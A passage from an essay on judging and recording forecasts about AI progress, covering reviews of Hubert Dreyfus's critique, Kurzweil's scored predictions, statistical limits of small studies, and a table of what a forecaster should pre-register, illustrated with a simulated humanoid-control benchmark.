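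Both reviews are favorable to Hubert Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues say he was often "right for the right reasons", for instance about the trouble computers would have with ambiguous language, but that he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. They also think people in 1965 had good grounds for doubting an outsider who contradicted the experts. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus convincing, but admits that he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next 50 years.

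One critic being largely right is weak evidence about critics in general. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book that attacked AI, relying heavily on a theorem in logic. Muehlhauser found it so unpersuasive that he stopped after four chapters, and few people now remember it.

Armstrong and colleagues also separate progress that needs only hard work and resources, which is much easier to forecast, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve years later, in November 2026. Superforecasters had been giving only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of that year.

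Neither review measures how well the three tests work, and a small study would not settle the question. Suppose a study of ten successes and ten failures found that eight successes and four failures had passed a test. Successes would have passed twice as often, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 0.9 to 4.5, so the test might still be worthless.

### What to write down beforehand

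A forecaster can avoid much of the trouble with hindsight by recording six things before the results come in. The example below uses the simulated humanoid, which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled successfully in 61 of 100 episodes:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Success in at least 95 of 100 episodes of the same ten tasks |
| Method | A general-purpose language model with no separate program for controlling the body |
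| Input | Training compute, as estimated by someone outside the company |
| Error categories | Falling over, misjudging a distance, choosing the wrong action, running out of time |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Result that would count against the claim | With ten times the compute, one of the larger groups of errors has not shrunk |

These error categories are guesses. A real forecaster would watch the 39 failures first, and have two people sort them separately to see whether they agree. The forecaster should also give a starting probability and say how far each possible result would change it.

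Someone with no stake in the result should score the predictions. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing two extra years. The volunteers chose "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time. Kurzweil's own review, which counted the predictions differently, found 102 of 108 correct.

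If supporters of a programme decline to commit themselves, others can work out what it implies and record that. Armstrong and colleagues did this even for John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about whether a computer that converses in Chinese understands the language. They warn against choosing a version that is easy to refute, or one too weak to refute at all.

Plans also have to change as researchers learn. ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, which is sensible in research. A forecaster can revise a forecast in the same way, as long as the old version stays on record and somebody still scores it.
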